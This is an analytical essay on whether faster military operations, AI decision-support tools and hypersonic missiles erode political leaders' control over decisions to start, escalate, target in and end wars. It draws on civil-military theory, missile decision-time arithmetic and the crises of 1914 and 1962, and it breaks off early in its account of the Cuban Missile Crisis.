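# Civilian and political control over war decisions when operations outpace deliberation

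## Who decides on war, and why faster operations might weaken their control

Civilian control of the military means that the armed forces are subordinate to civilian authorities, who make the final decisions on the use of force. In a democracy, this control rests on two acts of delegation. The public delegates governing to a government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military (Air University, *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations*). Under US law, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise (statute reproduced in National Defense University (NDU) Press, 2017).

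Japan had no principle of civilian control of the military before 1945. Its imperial constitution treated command of the army and navy as independent of the civilian government. In an October 2025 statement, Japan's prime minister listed this among the reasons politicians failed to keep the country out of war ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

Political control is narrower than civilian control. It is the practical ability of civilian authorities to shape, refuse or stop a particular military action, not just their formal right to do so. A president who can legally cancel a strike but hears of it only after the missiles have landed still has civilian control, but has lost political control of that strike. This distinction has become a current issue because the United States has used AI software in its 2026 war with Iran to get targeting information to commanders faster, as *What is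 Human in Judgment* (2026) notes.

### Three views of what civilians should control

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), described the basic difficulty of civilian control as reconciling a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask with one subordinate enough to do only what they authorize.

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should decide when to use force and for what ends, while officers plan and run the operations, stay out of politics, and get a free hand in their own domain. He called this "objective control", and it still shapes how the US military trains its officers. Brooks (2020) says in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* that it serves them badly. Objective control needs a clear line between political and military activity, and Brooks argues that in many conflicts the political, strategic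 and tactical levels don't divide neatly.

Eliot Cohen, who studied under Huntington, called objective control the "normal theory." His book *Supreme Command* (2002) is about four wartime leaders who repeatedly violated it. The National Interest's *Fighting Men* identifies them as Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. They learned enough about military detail to ask their generals uncomfortable questions, but did not dictate the answers. Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command* explains that Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue," in which both sides speak bluntly and nobody doubts that the civilian has final authority. In a PBS interview, also titled *Supreme Command*, Cohen said these leaders were willing to ask about absolutely everything.

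*Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2005) treats civilians as principals and the military as their agent, much as an economist would treat an owner and a manager. In this theory, officers do not obey automatically but weigh the chance that civilians will catch and punish them if they do something else. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes the agent as either "working" or "shirking", and the principal must choose how intrusively to monitor. The more effort monitoring takes, the less of it civilians are likely to do.

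Faster operations would weaken civilian control to different degrees under these three theories. On Huntington's view, politicians who have no time to intervene in a battle lose no rightful control, provided they still set its purpose. Cohen's kind of leader loses a great deal of control, since probing takes time. For Feaver, speed makes it harder to monitor an act before it happens, so civilians have to rely more on inspection and punishment afterwards.

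### Four decisions about a war

Debates about war powers tend to focus on how wars begin. In a *Yale Law Journal* Forum essay, Ingber discusses Matthew Waxman's criticism that these debates neglect how Congress manages a war already under way. At least four decisions need to be considered separately, because different people make them and they normally take very different amounts of time.

The head of government usually decides whether to start a war, with some say for the legislature. The legislature's role varies widely by country, and DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, has published a survey of the rules in 49 states. Some parliaments, including Germany's, can veto a deployment before it happens. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but *Delegating War Powers* (2024), a law review article, found that every major American war in the previous sixty years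 rested on authority that Congress had handed to the president. The article treats that handover as the real constitutional question. Deliberation takes days at its fastest and more often weeks. Congress passed an authorization three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 2002 Iraq authorization took about three weeks from the White House's draft to the final vote, and the invasion came five months later. When an attack is already in progress, leaders act alone in whatever time they have.

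Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The head of government and a few ministers or advisers generally decide whether to escalate, often without a new vote. In 2009, Barack Obama spent most of the autumn reviewing strategy in Afghanistan before deciding to send more troops. A decision to retaliate for a single attack may take a day or less.

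Politicians rarely choose individual targets. They approve the categories of targets, the limits and some sensitive cases, and commanders choose the rest under rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where, against whom and how the military may use force. The US cycle for planning air missions has traditionally taken about three days, but a target that is about to move may leave only minutes to act.

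Ending a war tends to be slowest. A president or prime minister can order a halt and a legislature can cut off funding, but the enemy has to stop too. The law professor Ashley Deeks told the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute that Congress took years to act decisively on Korea and Vietnam, and that opposition grew only as those wars stalled or went badly.

These individual cases give orders of magnitude at best, but the times range from minutes to years. An hour saved by software could transform a targeting decision but make no difference to a peace negotiation.

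### Weapons that act and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, uses essentially this definition and observes that international debate has centred on such weapons. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or plans while a person formally decides. Project Maven, a Pentagon program, began as a decision-support system that used machine learning to flag objects in drone footage for human analysts. Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, argues in Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) that decision-support systems currently matter more than autonomous weapons, and that their defining feature is acceleration.

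The same split exists in decisions about war and peace. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter a state's decision to fight. The first is automated self-defence, where a machine's response starts the conflict. For example, two sides' underwater drones might react to each other until they exchange fire, or a system might answer a cyber attack without human approval. The second is advice, where software predicts what an adversary will do or recommends a course of action, and leaders still make the final decision. Erskine and Miller think more direct use of AI in such decisions is inevitable, though they also call their forecast speculative.

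With an autonomous weapon, clearly no person approves the individual attack. Human control is harder to judge with decision-support systems, because someone does approve the attack but the approval may mean little. Formal authority does not guarantee a leader a real opportunity to refuse. The leader must also know that a choice is pending, understand it well enough to object, have an alternative, and still be able to stop the act.

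Lack of time is one way to lose that opportunity. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building on a crowded screen, and the commander loses sight of all the other possibilities. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects supervision under such conditions to turn into rubber-stamping. The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision. The figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. These drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of their situation, and their awareness keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds may be enough for an operator to notice a mistake, but it is not enough to weigh whether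 to widen a war.

Control can also weaken for reasons unrelated to speed. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that a state can keep a human nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the options and how the model behaves. A leader could spend a week on such a choice and still not control it. Erskine and Miller worry about both problems in nuclear decisions, where leaders might endorse outputs they can neither understand nor audit.

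### The tempo argument

The claim that speed empties political control of its content has three premises:

1. Military operations now run faster than political deliberation.
2. Authority over an act is real only if leaders can deliberate before it.
3. The side that waits loses, so nobody can afford to wait.

The conclusion is that political control becomes nominal. Leaders keep their titles, their legal powers and perhaps a final approval to give, but events no longer depend on their judgment. If operations move faster than leaders can deliberate, and authority requires deliberation, then leaders who accept that pace have only nominal control, even without the premise about waiting. That premise is meant to rule out the obvious reply that leaders could slow operations down.

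The argument that speed weakens political control over war is older than AI. The French theorist Paul Virilio made speed a subject of political study in the 1970s. The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* reports that he drew on the short timescale of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, and Illuminations' *Virilio, War, and Technology* summarizes his view that technologies of speed destroy the time for deliberation and consensus. Tshilidzi Marwala updates the argument in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026). He writes that algorithms compress decisions that took hours into seconds or milliseconds, while diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design. He warns that if the gap keeps widening, control over peace and war may pass from elected officials to autonomous systems.

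Some complaints about slow political decisions don't involve AI. RAND's *Death by Nemawashi* (2025) warns that *nemawashi*, the Japanese habit of building consensus through repeated consultation, could delay political approval when US forces need to move. RAND attributes part of the delay to officials who want to dilute their responsibility for a risky decision. Critics have also long called parliaments too cumbersome for security policy, but Mello considers this view less convincing since the end of the Cold War (*Parliaments in security policy*, 2018).

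Some writers welcome the premise that the side that waits will lose, and others dread it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* treats the human at the "decide" step as the limit on the whole cycle, and warns that adversaries are moving to machine speed faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same pressure with alarm, predicting that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because failing to adopt the better system looks irresponsible. In law, the pressure may lead to delegation, in which a superior grants authority to act without asking again. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* predicts that presidents will face demands to delegate authority for "hyperwar", combat too fast for human decisions, and notes that any delegation below the secretary of defense moves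 control from civilians to officers. This has happened before, when Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons.

The doubters mostly accept that operations have sped up, but they reject the idea that technology determines the consequences. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap in accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", and calls AI a possible "moral car wash" for leaders who want to feel that a machine authorized the violence. Mohammed likewise describes acceleration as a political choice that institutions can resist. According to *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, human authority over more autonomous systems shifts to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorization. This makes responsibility harder to trace, but it does not mean that human authority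 has vanished. Renic considers another objection, that AI is unlikely ever to be the main factor in whether states start large wars and is more likely to inform limited strikes.

Each premise can be tested against evidence. The claim that operations outrun deliberation depends on how long each takes, but Marwala's figures of seconds and milliseconds measure only the machines. If records showed that leaders had days to decide whether to start or widen a war, even though individual strikes took minutes, the premise would be false for those decisions but still hold for targeting. The premise would also be weaker if software improved deliberation itself. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognize that an adversary is acting out of fear.

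Cases where leaders had no time at the critical moment, but their forces followed instructions the leaders had written earlier, would count against the premise that authority requires deliberation before the act. Cases where leaders had ample time but weak control would also matter, since they would show that something other than speed had weakened it. Obama's Afghanistan review may be one. Accounts that Brooks cites describe commanders who pressed for more troops, seemed closed to other options, and sought support from allies in Congress and the press, which created a public perception that they were limiting the president's choices. Experiments can help answer the narrower question of whether people who get advice from a machine still exercise judgment. *What is Human in Judgment* compared West Point cadets with the general public on a hypothetical target-identification task, and its results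 suggest but do not prove that the cadets' training makes appropriate use of AI more likely.

Examples of states that paused without losing anything, or struck first without gaining anything, would weaken the premise that nobody can wait, as would agreements to give up speed. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that automatic nuclear retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence, but they find almost no support for it anywhere. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests extending this principle by having each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their military systems. But peacetime pledges are weak evidence until a government has kept one in a crisis when it believed that doing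 so would put it at a disadvantage.

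## How much time leaders have, and what hypersonic missiles change

The first premise of the tempo argument looks strongest in a missile attack, because nobody can slow a missile after launch. Decision time is the time left to deliberate between learning of an event and the last moment when a choice still matters. It is always shorter than the missile's flight time if leaders must choose before impact, but it can be much longer if they can wait until after it.

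Suppose a president wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Impact then sets the deadline, and the calculation is a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − time to detect the launch − time to assess and report it − time to transmit and carry out the order

Intercontinental missiles leave leaders the most time to decide. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) puts the flight time over 10,000 km at about 35 minutes, and most accounts of a Russian attack on the United States use 30. Infrared satellites detect the rocket while its engines burn, in the first three to five minutes. Staff then check whether the signal is real. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, reports that the US system requires confirmation from two sources that work on different physical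 principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The president next joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, where the head of US Strategic Command explains the options (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Carrying out the order also takes time. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that US Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

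Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ considerably. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten minutes. If execution takes seven minutes, Lewis's figure implies about 20 minutes for detection, assessment and briefing, and Blair's implies at least 13. No such attack has happened, so the difference comes from assumptions about how fast people would work.

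Chambers and colleagues disagree with another of the formula's assumptions, that each step waits for the one before. In their account, officials move back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, so a president can start thinking about a response while analysts are still checking the attack. That overlap gives the president some extra time, though probably not much when the whole window is half an hour.

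The president has the most formal authority and the least time when deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles. Only the president can order a launch, no one else has to agree, and no one can recall the missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* credits the procedure with keeping the decision out of the military's hands. The procedure therefore protects civilian control very well, but it leaves political control dependent on a few minutes of thought.

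### When impact is not the deadline

All of this applies only if the leader has to act before the warheads land. Chambers and colleagues argue that this would rarely be true for the United States. Its missile submarines are very hard to find at sea, and its bombers can move if they get enough warning. Only the missiles in fixed silos can't hide or move. An attack on a few silos would put little pressure on a president to act quickly, because hundreds of other missiles would remain. The pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which the study considers extremely unlikely. In other cases, a president could absorb the attack, find out what had happened, and decide over hours or days.

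The leader, or someone else with legal authority and a working link to the forces, also has to survive. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. Submarines that can wait for weeks don't remove the deadline if nobody can give them an order. Chambers and colleagues therefore regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. A missile aimed at a capital from close range can create more pressure than a larger attack on distant silos.

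### A worked example over 3,000 kilometres

Hypersonic weapons fly at five times the speed of sound or more and can manoeuvre on the way to the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) describes two main types. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, then separates and glides to the target. A hypersonic cruise missile uses an air-breathing engine called a scramjet. Glide vehicles matter more to the question of decision time because cruise missiles are unlikely to match their speed or range.

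A glider that averages 3 km per second covers 3,000 km in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. That distance is realistic, since the US Army's Dark Eagle glide weapon has a reported range of 1,725 miles (nearly 2,800 km), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026).

A ballistic missile on its most energy-efficient path would spend about 15 minutes in unpowered flight over the same 3,000 km, according to the standard equations of motion. The boost adds roughly another minute. The Atlantic Council's *The hypersonic imperative* (2025) says a subsonic cruise missile needs about an hour to fly 500 miles, so 3,000 km would take it nearly four hours.

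The table below uses three minutes for detection and seven minutes for execution. The first figure is the boost time that *Space-based Missile Defense* assumes for a long-range missile, and the second is from RAND.

| Minutes | Glide vehicle | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time over 3,000 km | 17 | 16 |
| Detection and first report | −3 | −3 |
| Transmitting and carrying out a launch order | −7 | −7 |
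| Left for assessment, briefing and decision | 7 | 6 |

The time in the last row must also cover assessment and briefing. If those two steps took five minutes, the leader would have two minutes to decide against the glider and one against the ballistic missile. If they took as long as they do in Lewis's timeline, they would exceed the time available in both cases. At this range, a state that depends on launching before impact has little or no time to decide, whichever missile its enemy chooses.

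The result is sensitive to the assumed average speed. At about one mile per second, the bottom of the hypersonic range, the same trip takes 31 minutes.

### Do hypersonic missiles leave leaders less time?

Many people have said that hypersonic missiles give leaders less time to decide. According to the space journalist Leonard David, a RAND study on the spread of these missiles warned that some decisions would have to be made within six minutes. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that a ballistic missile would take roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States and that a hypersonic weapon could take half as long or less, depending on its design and where it was launched from. The launch point matters a lot because moving the launcher closer shortens the flight of any missile.

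In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) tested the claim about speed by comparing a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental US vehicle, with a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same type of rocket. The difference in arrival time therefore came from the path, not from the booster.

In the model, the glider loses about 1 km per second when it pulls up into level flight after falling back into the atmosphere. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) gives a similar loss for a glider released from orbit. Drag from the air that holds the glider up then slows it further, and one that begins its glide at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km. A ballistic warhead avoids nearly all of this loss because it spends most of its flight in space.

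A ballistic warhead on the most efficient intercontinental path climbs more than 1,000 km before coming down, and this longer route makes it arrive somewhat later than a glider. But a ballistic missile can also fly a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, and arrive before the glider. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders won't cut the time needed to deliver a warhead between the United States, Russia and China.

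Their results are based on the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011. Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether it is a good model for newer weapons, noting that the study accepts that better designs would change the numbers significantly. The delivery times are also for ranges of about 6,000 to 8,500 km, so they are of little use for judging regional strikes. Official analysis still supports the basic comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in May, states that a glider reaches its target in minutes where an aircraft or subsonic cruise missile takes hours, but travels no faster than a ballistic warhead.

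#### Late detection by radar

A better argument that gliders shorten decision time is that ground radar detects them later than ballistic missiles. Ground radar can't detect objects below the horizon, and gliders fly low, so Tracy and Wright put the detection range at a few hundred kilometres. A glider 600 km away and moving at 3 km per second is 200 seconds from its target. A ballistic missile on the 3,000 km route climbs to about 650 km, so based on geometry alone, a powerful radar at the target could detect it about 11 minutes before impact. For a country with only ground radar, the glider cuts warning time from about 11 minutes to a little over three.

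The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report says that delayed detection leaves less time for decisions, but its evidence is about ground radar. The United States and Russia have had infrared warning satellites since the 1970s, and these can detect the launch of the large rocket that a hypersonic glider needs. The 2026 primer likewise says that the United States would probably detect the launch, though it could not predict the flight path.

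It is less certain how well satellites can track a glider after launch. Friction heats the glider to well over 1,000 degrees. Tracy and Wright calculate that if it starts its glide at 6 km per second, the older US satellites could detect it for the first 19 minutes, about three quarters of its maximum range, and the newer ones could follow it for nearly the whole way. By the time it became too dim for the newer satellites, it could turn aside by no more than about 200 km, which leaves a possible target area about the size of Pennsylvania. Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said in 2018 that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what US satellites usually track, and defense officials have called the existing sensors insufficient. Griffin and Tracy and Wright could all be right, since a glider can be much dimmer than a rocket plume and still bright enough to detect.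 But Tracy and Wright had to rely on public estimates of the satellites' sensitivity, so they can't settle how well the system tracks gliders in practice.

Late radar detection could delay a decision even in a country with good satellites if its rules require both infrared and radar confirmation. Because of the glider's path, radar may not detect it until it is a few minutes away. Staff could have a launch report at minute three and still be waiting for radar at minute 13. Radars placed well forward would help if the glider passed near them. Governments could also accept confirmation from a second kind of satellite sensor, or decide on one source, with a greater risk of acting on a false alarm.

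Uncertainty about the target makes the decision harder, since leaders may know that a glider is coming without knowing where it will land or whether its warhead is nuclear. They would need more time to decide than they would against a ballistic missile but would have about the same amount.

#### Short warning before hypersonic missiles

Leaders faced similar deadlines long before anyone deployed a hypersonic glider. Blair said in a Q&A with *Princeton Alumni Weekly* that the US launch procedure dates from the early 1960s, when planners had to deal with land-based missiles that could arrive in 30 minutes and submarine missiles that could arrive in 15. Hyten's "half of 30 minutes" is the same as that submarine figure. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, now in the National Security Archive, called firing on warning the best military answer to the threat from Soviet submarines.

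Short distances can also leave leaders little time, even with ordinary weapons. A ballistic missile fired at a target 300 km away lands after about four minutes. On the Atlantic Council's figures, a hypersonic cruise missile covers 500 miles in under ten minutes, while a subsonic one takes about ten minutes to cover 80 miles. Countries that border an armed rival have had short warning times for decades. Hypersonic missiles increase the distance from which a country can be attacked by a fast weapon that manoeuvres and flies low. The change is largest for countries that previously faced mainly aircraft and cruise missiles, and smallest for those already within range of ballistic missiles.

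Some proposed uses of gliders would lengthen the warning. China reportedly tested one in 2021 on a fractional orbital system, which puts a weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say this could let China attack over the South Pole and avoid US sensors that face north. But *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* calculates that a glider released this way and flown to its full range would fly for more than 20 minutes after re-entry, too long for an attack that relies on short flight time.

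Combat has added little evidence so far. Russia fired its Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 and advertised it as hypersonic. The Pentagon described it as an intermediate-range ballistic missile, and nearly all missiles of that type exceed five times the speed of sound. It isn't hypersonic under the Congressional Research Service's definition, which excludes weapons on a ballistic path. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that it flew for about 15 minutes, well within the range familiar from older missiles. Moscow said it had notified Washington 30 minutes before the launch. If so, the United States got twice as much warning from the message as from the flight itself, but Ukraine got no such notice.

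The United States has even less experience with hypersonic missiles. In April 2026, US officers asked to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026). That request doesn't show how much warning the missile's targets would have.

### Can automation give leaders time back?

If software shortens detection, assessment or execution, leaders could use the minutes saved to deliberate. In Lewis's timeline, cutting the roughly 20 minutes of detection, assessment and briefing to 10 would increase the president's time to decide from two or three minutes to 12 or 13, even with no change in the missiles' speed. On this view, AI could weaken the tempo argument in the case where it looks strongest.

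Chambers and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2019, without relying on AI. They recommended better warning before an attack, quicker assessment after one, and displays that would help a president understand the situation faster than a voice conference can. The Air Force was already leading work on such a tool. Newer software could presumably do more of this, but it can't make a rocket climb faster or bring a low-flying glider over the radar horizon. It also can't shorten the time a president takes to wake up, as in a scenario The Japan Times describes in which the warning arrives at 3 a.m.

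Faster execution can also give leaders more time to decide, because they can order a strike later and still hit the target. Suppose a target 3,000 km away will move in four hours. A leader who has only subsonic cruise missiles must order the strike within about 15 minutes. With the glider from the worked example, the same leader could think for more than three and a half hours. But the side that owns the hypersonic weapon gains this time only if its commanders are willing to hold their fire, and militaries usually want fast weapons so that they can strike sooner.

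The purpose of a warning system determines who gets the time it saves. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that sets different priorities for two kinds of attack. For missiles fired at forces in a region, it puts fast reporting ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. Ground stations in the region process satellite data and can send it directly to tactical networks. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a warning, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. The minutes saved sensibly go to troops who need to take cover and crews who might shoot the missile down, rather than to a president or prime minister.

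The instruction requires warning of an attack on North America to be unambiguous as well as timely. The time saved by faster analysis might therefore go into more checks instead of a longer presidential conference. A leader would then have better information, but no more time to think about it.

Leaders are most likely to get the time saved when the enemy's missile sets the deadline, so that their own side gains nothing by acting early. It also helps if staff bring the leader in at the first credible alert rather than after finishing their analysis. The leader must also be able to understand the information quickly, since a recommendation that a machine produces in ten seconds saves no time if the president then needs five minutes to understand it. Chambers and colleagues wanted advisers to practise their roles and the conference to use language that an elected official would understand.

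Warning before launch offers much larger gains, measured in hours or days. During the Cold War, US watch teams followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to notice changes, but Chambers and colleagues say this practice has since faded. Software that monitors bases and launchers could help restore it. But earlier warning can also create a deadline. In the study's example, intelligence shows that North Korea is about to move its mobile nuclear launchers out of their garrison to places where they would be harder to hit. American leaders would learn of the danger sooner, but might then feel they had to strike before the launchers left.

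According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report, some analysts doubt that the US command system can process data quickly enough to stop a hypersonic attack, and suggest that future systems may need to act autonomously. For a missile interceptor with one chance to fire, this may be the only practical choice. But the time saved then goes to firing the interceptor rather than to the leader's deliberation, and the leader's only part in the decision is to have approved the rules beforehand.

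## Whether less time led to worse decisions in past crises

Losing decision time matters only if leaders would have used it to decide better. This is hard to check because the crises that leave leaders the least time are often also the most dangerous.

### What the crisis data record

The largest collection of evidence is the International Crisis Behavior project, which codes confrontations between states so that researchers can compare them statistically. Its *Version 16* (2025) covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021 and 1,131 "crisis actors", which are states whose top decision-makers perceived a threat to basic values, a high probability of fighting, and a finite time to respond. Paul's *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (1995) explains that the project chose "finite" over "short" because pressure can come from how much leaders want to achieve as well as from how little time they have.

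The project therefore includes only states under some time pressure, but it doesn't measure how much. Its 2003 codebook, Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, lists 80 variables for each state, but none for how rushed the leaders felt. The closest variable counts the days between the moment leaders perceived the trigger and their major response, with the day of the trigger as day one. A reply after ten minutes therefore gets the same score as a reply after ten hours on the same day. Another limitation is that the variable measures how long leaders took, which may be much less than the time they had.

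The dataset alone therefore can't show how much perceived time pressure raises the risk of violence. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) used an extended version of it to study 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They modelled whether a challenged state responded violently and whether the challenger then did the same. The data confirmed five of their 18 hypotheses, including that states were more likely to meet a non-violent challenge without violence when the challenger had a large military budget or many allies. They say that stress and time constraints probably affect leaders too, but they left these out to concentrate on the characteristics of states, so they did not estimate the effect of time pressure.

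Perceived urgency can be coded from detailed case histories, as *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2009) does. The closest thing to a direct test of decision quality, Schafer and Crichlow's *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), also uses case histories. It coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 for the situation (including stress and time constraints), the structure of the decision-making group, and how the group handled information. Separately, 21 foreign policy experts rated how each decision affected national interests and the level of international conflict. The situation made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well groups handled information. Group structure and information handling were significantly related to the outcomes.

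This is evidence against the idea that haste is the main cause of bad decisions, though 31 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. It also fits Schafer and Crichlow's earlier *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which traced faulty decisions to leaders who didn't run discussions impartially, groups without methodical procedures, and pressure to agree. All of these problems can occur even when a president has months to decide.

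#### Danger can cause the time pressure

Even if a better dataset showed that rushed crises turned violent twice as often as slow ones, the rush might not have caused the violence. An enemy that has already decided to attack gives little warning, so its victim has little time and ends up at war whatever it decides. A grave threat can also make leaders feel rushed and make them more willing to fight. To isolate the effect of time, a researcher would need crises that were equally dangerous but, for some unrelated reason, left leaders different amounts of time, and there have been few of these.

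Leaders can also create the deadline themselves. Paul's opening example is George H. W. Bush's decision to attack Iraq in January 1991. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had argued for containing Iraq with sanctions and military pressure, which he thought might take a year or two. Bush reportedly answered, "I don't think there is time politically for that strategy." He expected support from allies and the American public to fade; he was not responding to an incoming attack. Paul calls this intermediate time pressure and thinks it can last up to about three years, whereas immediate time pressure comes at the height of a crisis. Intermediate time pressure has little to do with faster weapons.

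### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard example of events moving too fast for political leaders. A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary waited until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum, and gave it 48 hours to reply. It declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and by 4 August Germany, France and Britain were at war too. Leaders had more than five weeks, but most of the decisions that turned a Balkan war into a European one came in the last week.

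Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, tested whether leaders became more preoccupied with time as the crisis got worse. He divided diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia into 12 periods with roughly equal amounts of text, and coders recorded how often the writers treated time as a factor in their decisions. He then ranked the periods and compared those up to 28 July with those from 29 July onward. Paul reports that Holsti's later comparison of 1914 with the Cuban Missile Crisis found strong evidence that time becomes more important to leaders as a crisis intensifies, and that leaders under stress think more about the immediate future than the distant one. Holsti concluded that time pressure was probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis."

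The documents show what leaders wrote about, and leaders would write more about time as a war approached even if their judgment were perfect. Holsti's study also has evidence that the hurry was partly imagined. No power could deliver a sudden blow that would cripple an enemy's ability to fight back, but in the final week leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. Holsti inferred that being able to wait helps only if leaders think waiting is to their advantage and believe the other side thinks the same about its own position.

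The stronger claim about 1914 is that mobilisation timetables took the decision away from politicians. Holsti quotes the Russian general Dobrorolski as saying that once the moment for mobilisation is chosen, "there is no going back". Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. The Kaiser tried at the last minute to send the German army only against Russia, but the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible.

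The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged this account in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He argued that political leaders made their choices knowing that general mobilisation would probably mean war. Events in Russia support him. Tsar Nicholas approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day when his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him that war was coming anyway. The tsar was able to cancel the order, so he still had control despite the timetable. Sazonov then told the army's chief of staff to smash his telephone and disappear for the day, which made sense only if the tsar might change his mind again. In Germany, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg resisted his generals' demands for military measures until news of Russia's general mobilisation arrived.

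Trachtenberg has the better case on who decided and what they knew. The Kaiser's failure to redirect his army is harder to fit into that case, because a head of state gave an instruction and did not get his way. But he lost that option mainly because the general staff had prepared only one plan in the years before the war. Hermann von Staabs, a German general and railway expert, later argued in a book that the army could have redeployed to the east. More time in August might have helped, but a second plan drawn up in peacetime would have helped much more.

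Some of the clearest failures of political control in the summer of 1914 had little to do with speed. While Bethmann was urging Vienna to accept mediation, Moltke wired the Austrians to mobilise against Russia at once. In London, Winston Churchill, the civilian minister in charge of the navy, asked the cabinet on 1 August to call up the fleet reserves. The cabinet refused, and he ordered it anyway. On 25 July, Nicholas had added the Baltic fleet by hand to a list of forces to be mobilised, and none of his ministers warned him that Germany would see this as a hostile act, though a warning would have taken only about a minute.

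Misperception may also explain the outcome. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 increasingly exaggerated the desire for power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's, which increased the overall sense of threat. Winter contrasts this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which was resolved peacefully. A shortage of time may have made such distortions harder to correct, but they could also have developed over months.

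### October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best evidence that extra days help, because John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October. He announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, in a speech on the evening of 22 October. Nearly everything relevant to decision time happened in the six days before the speech.

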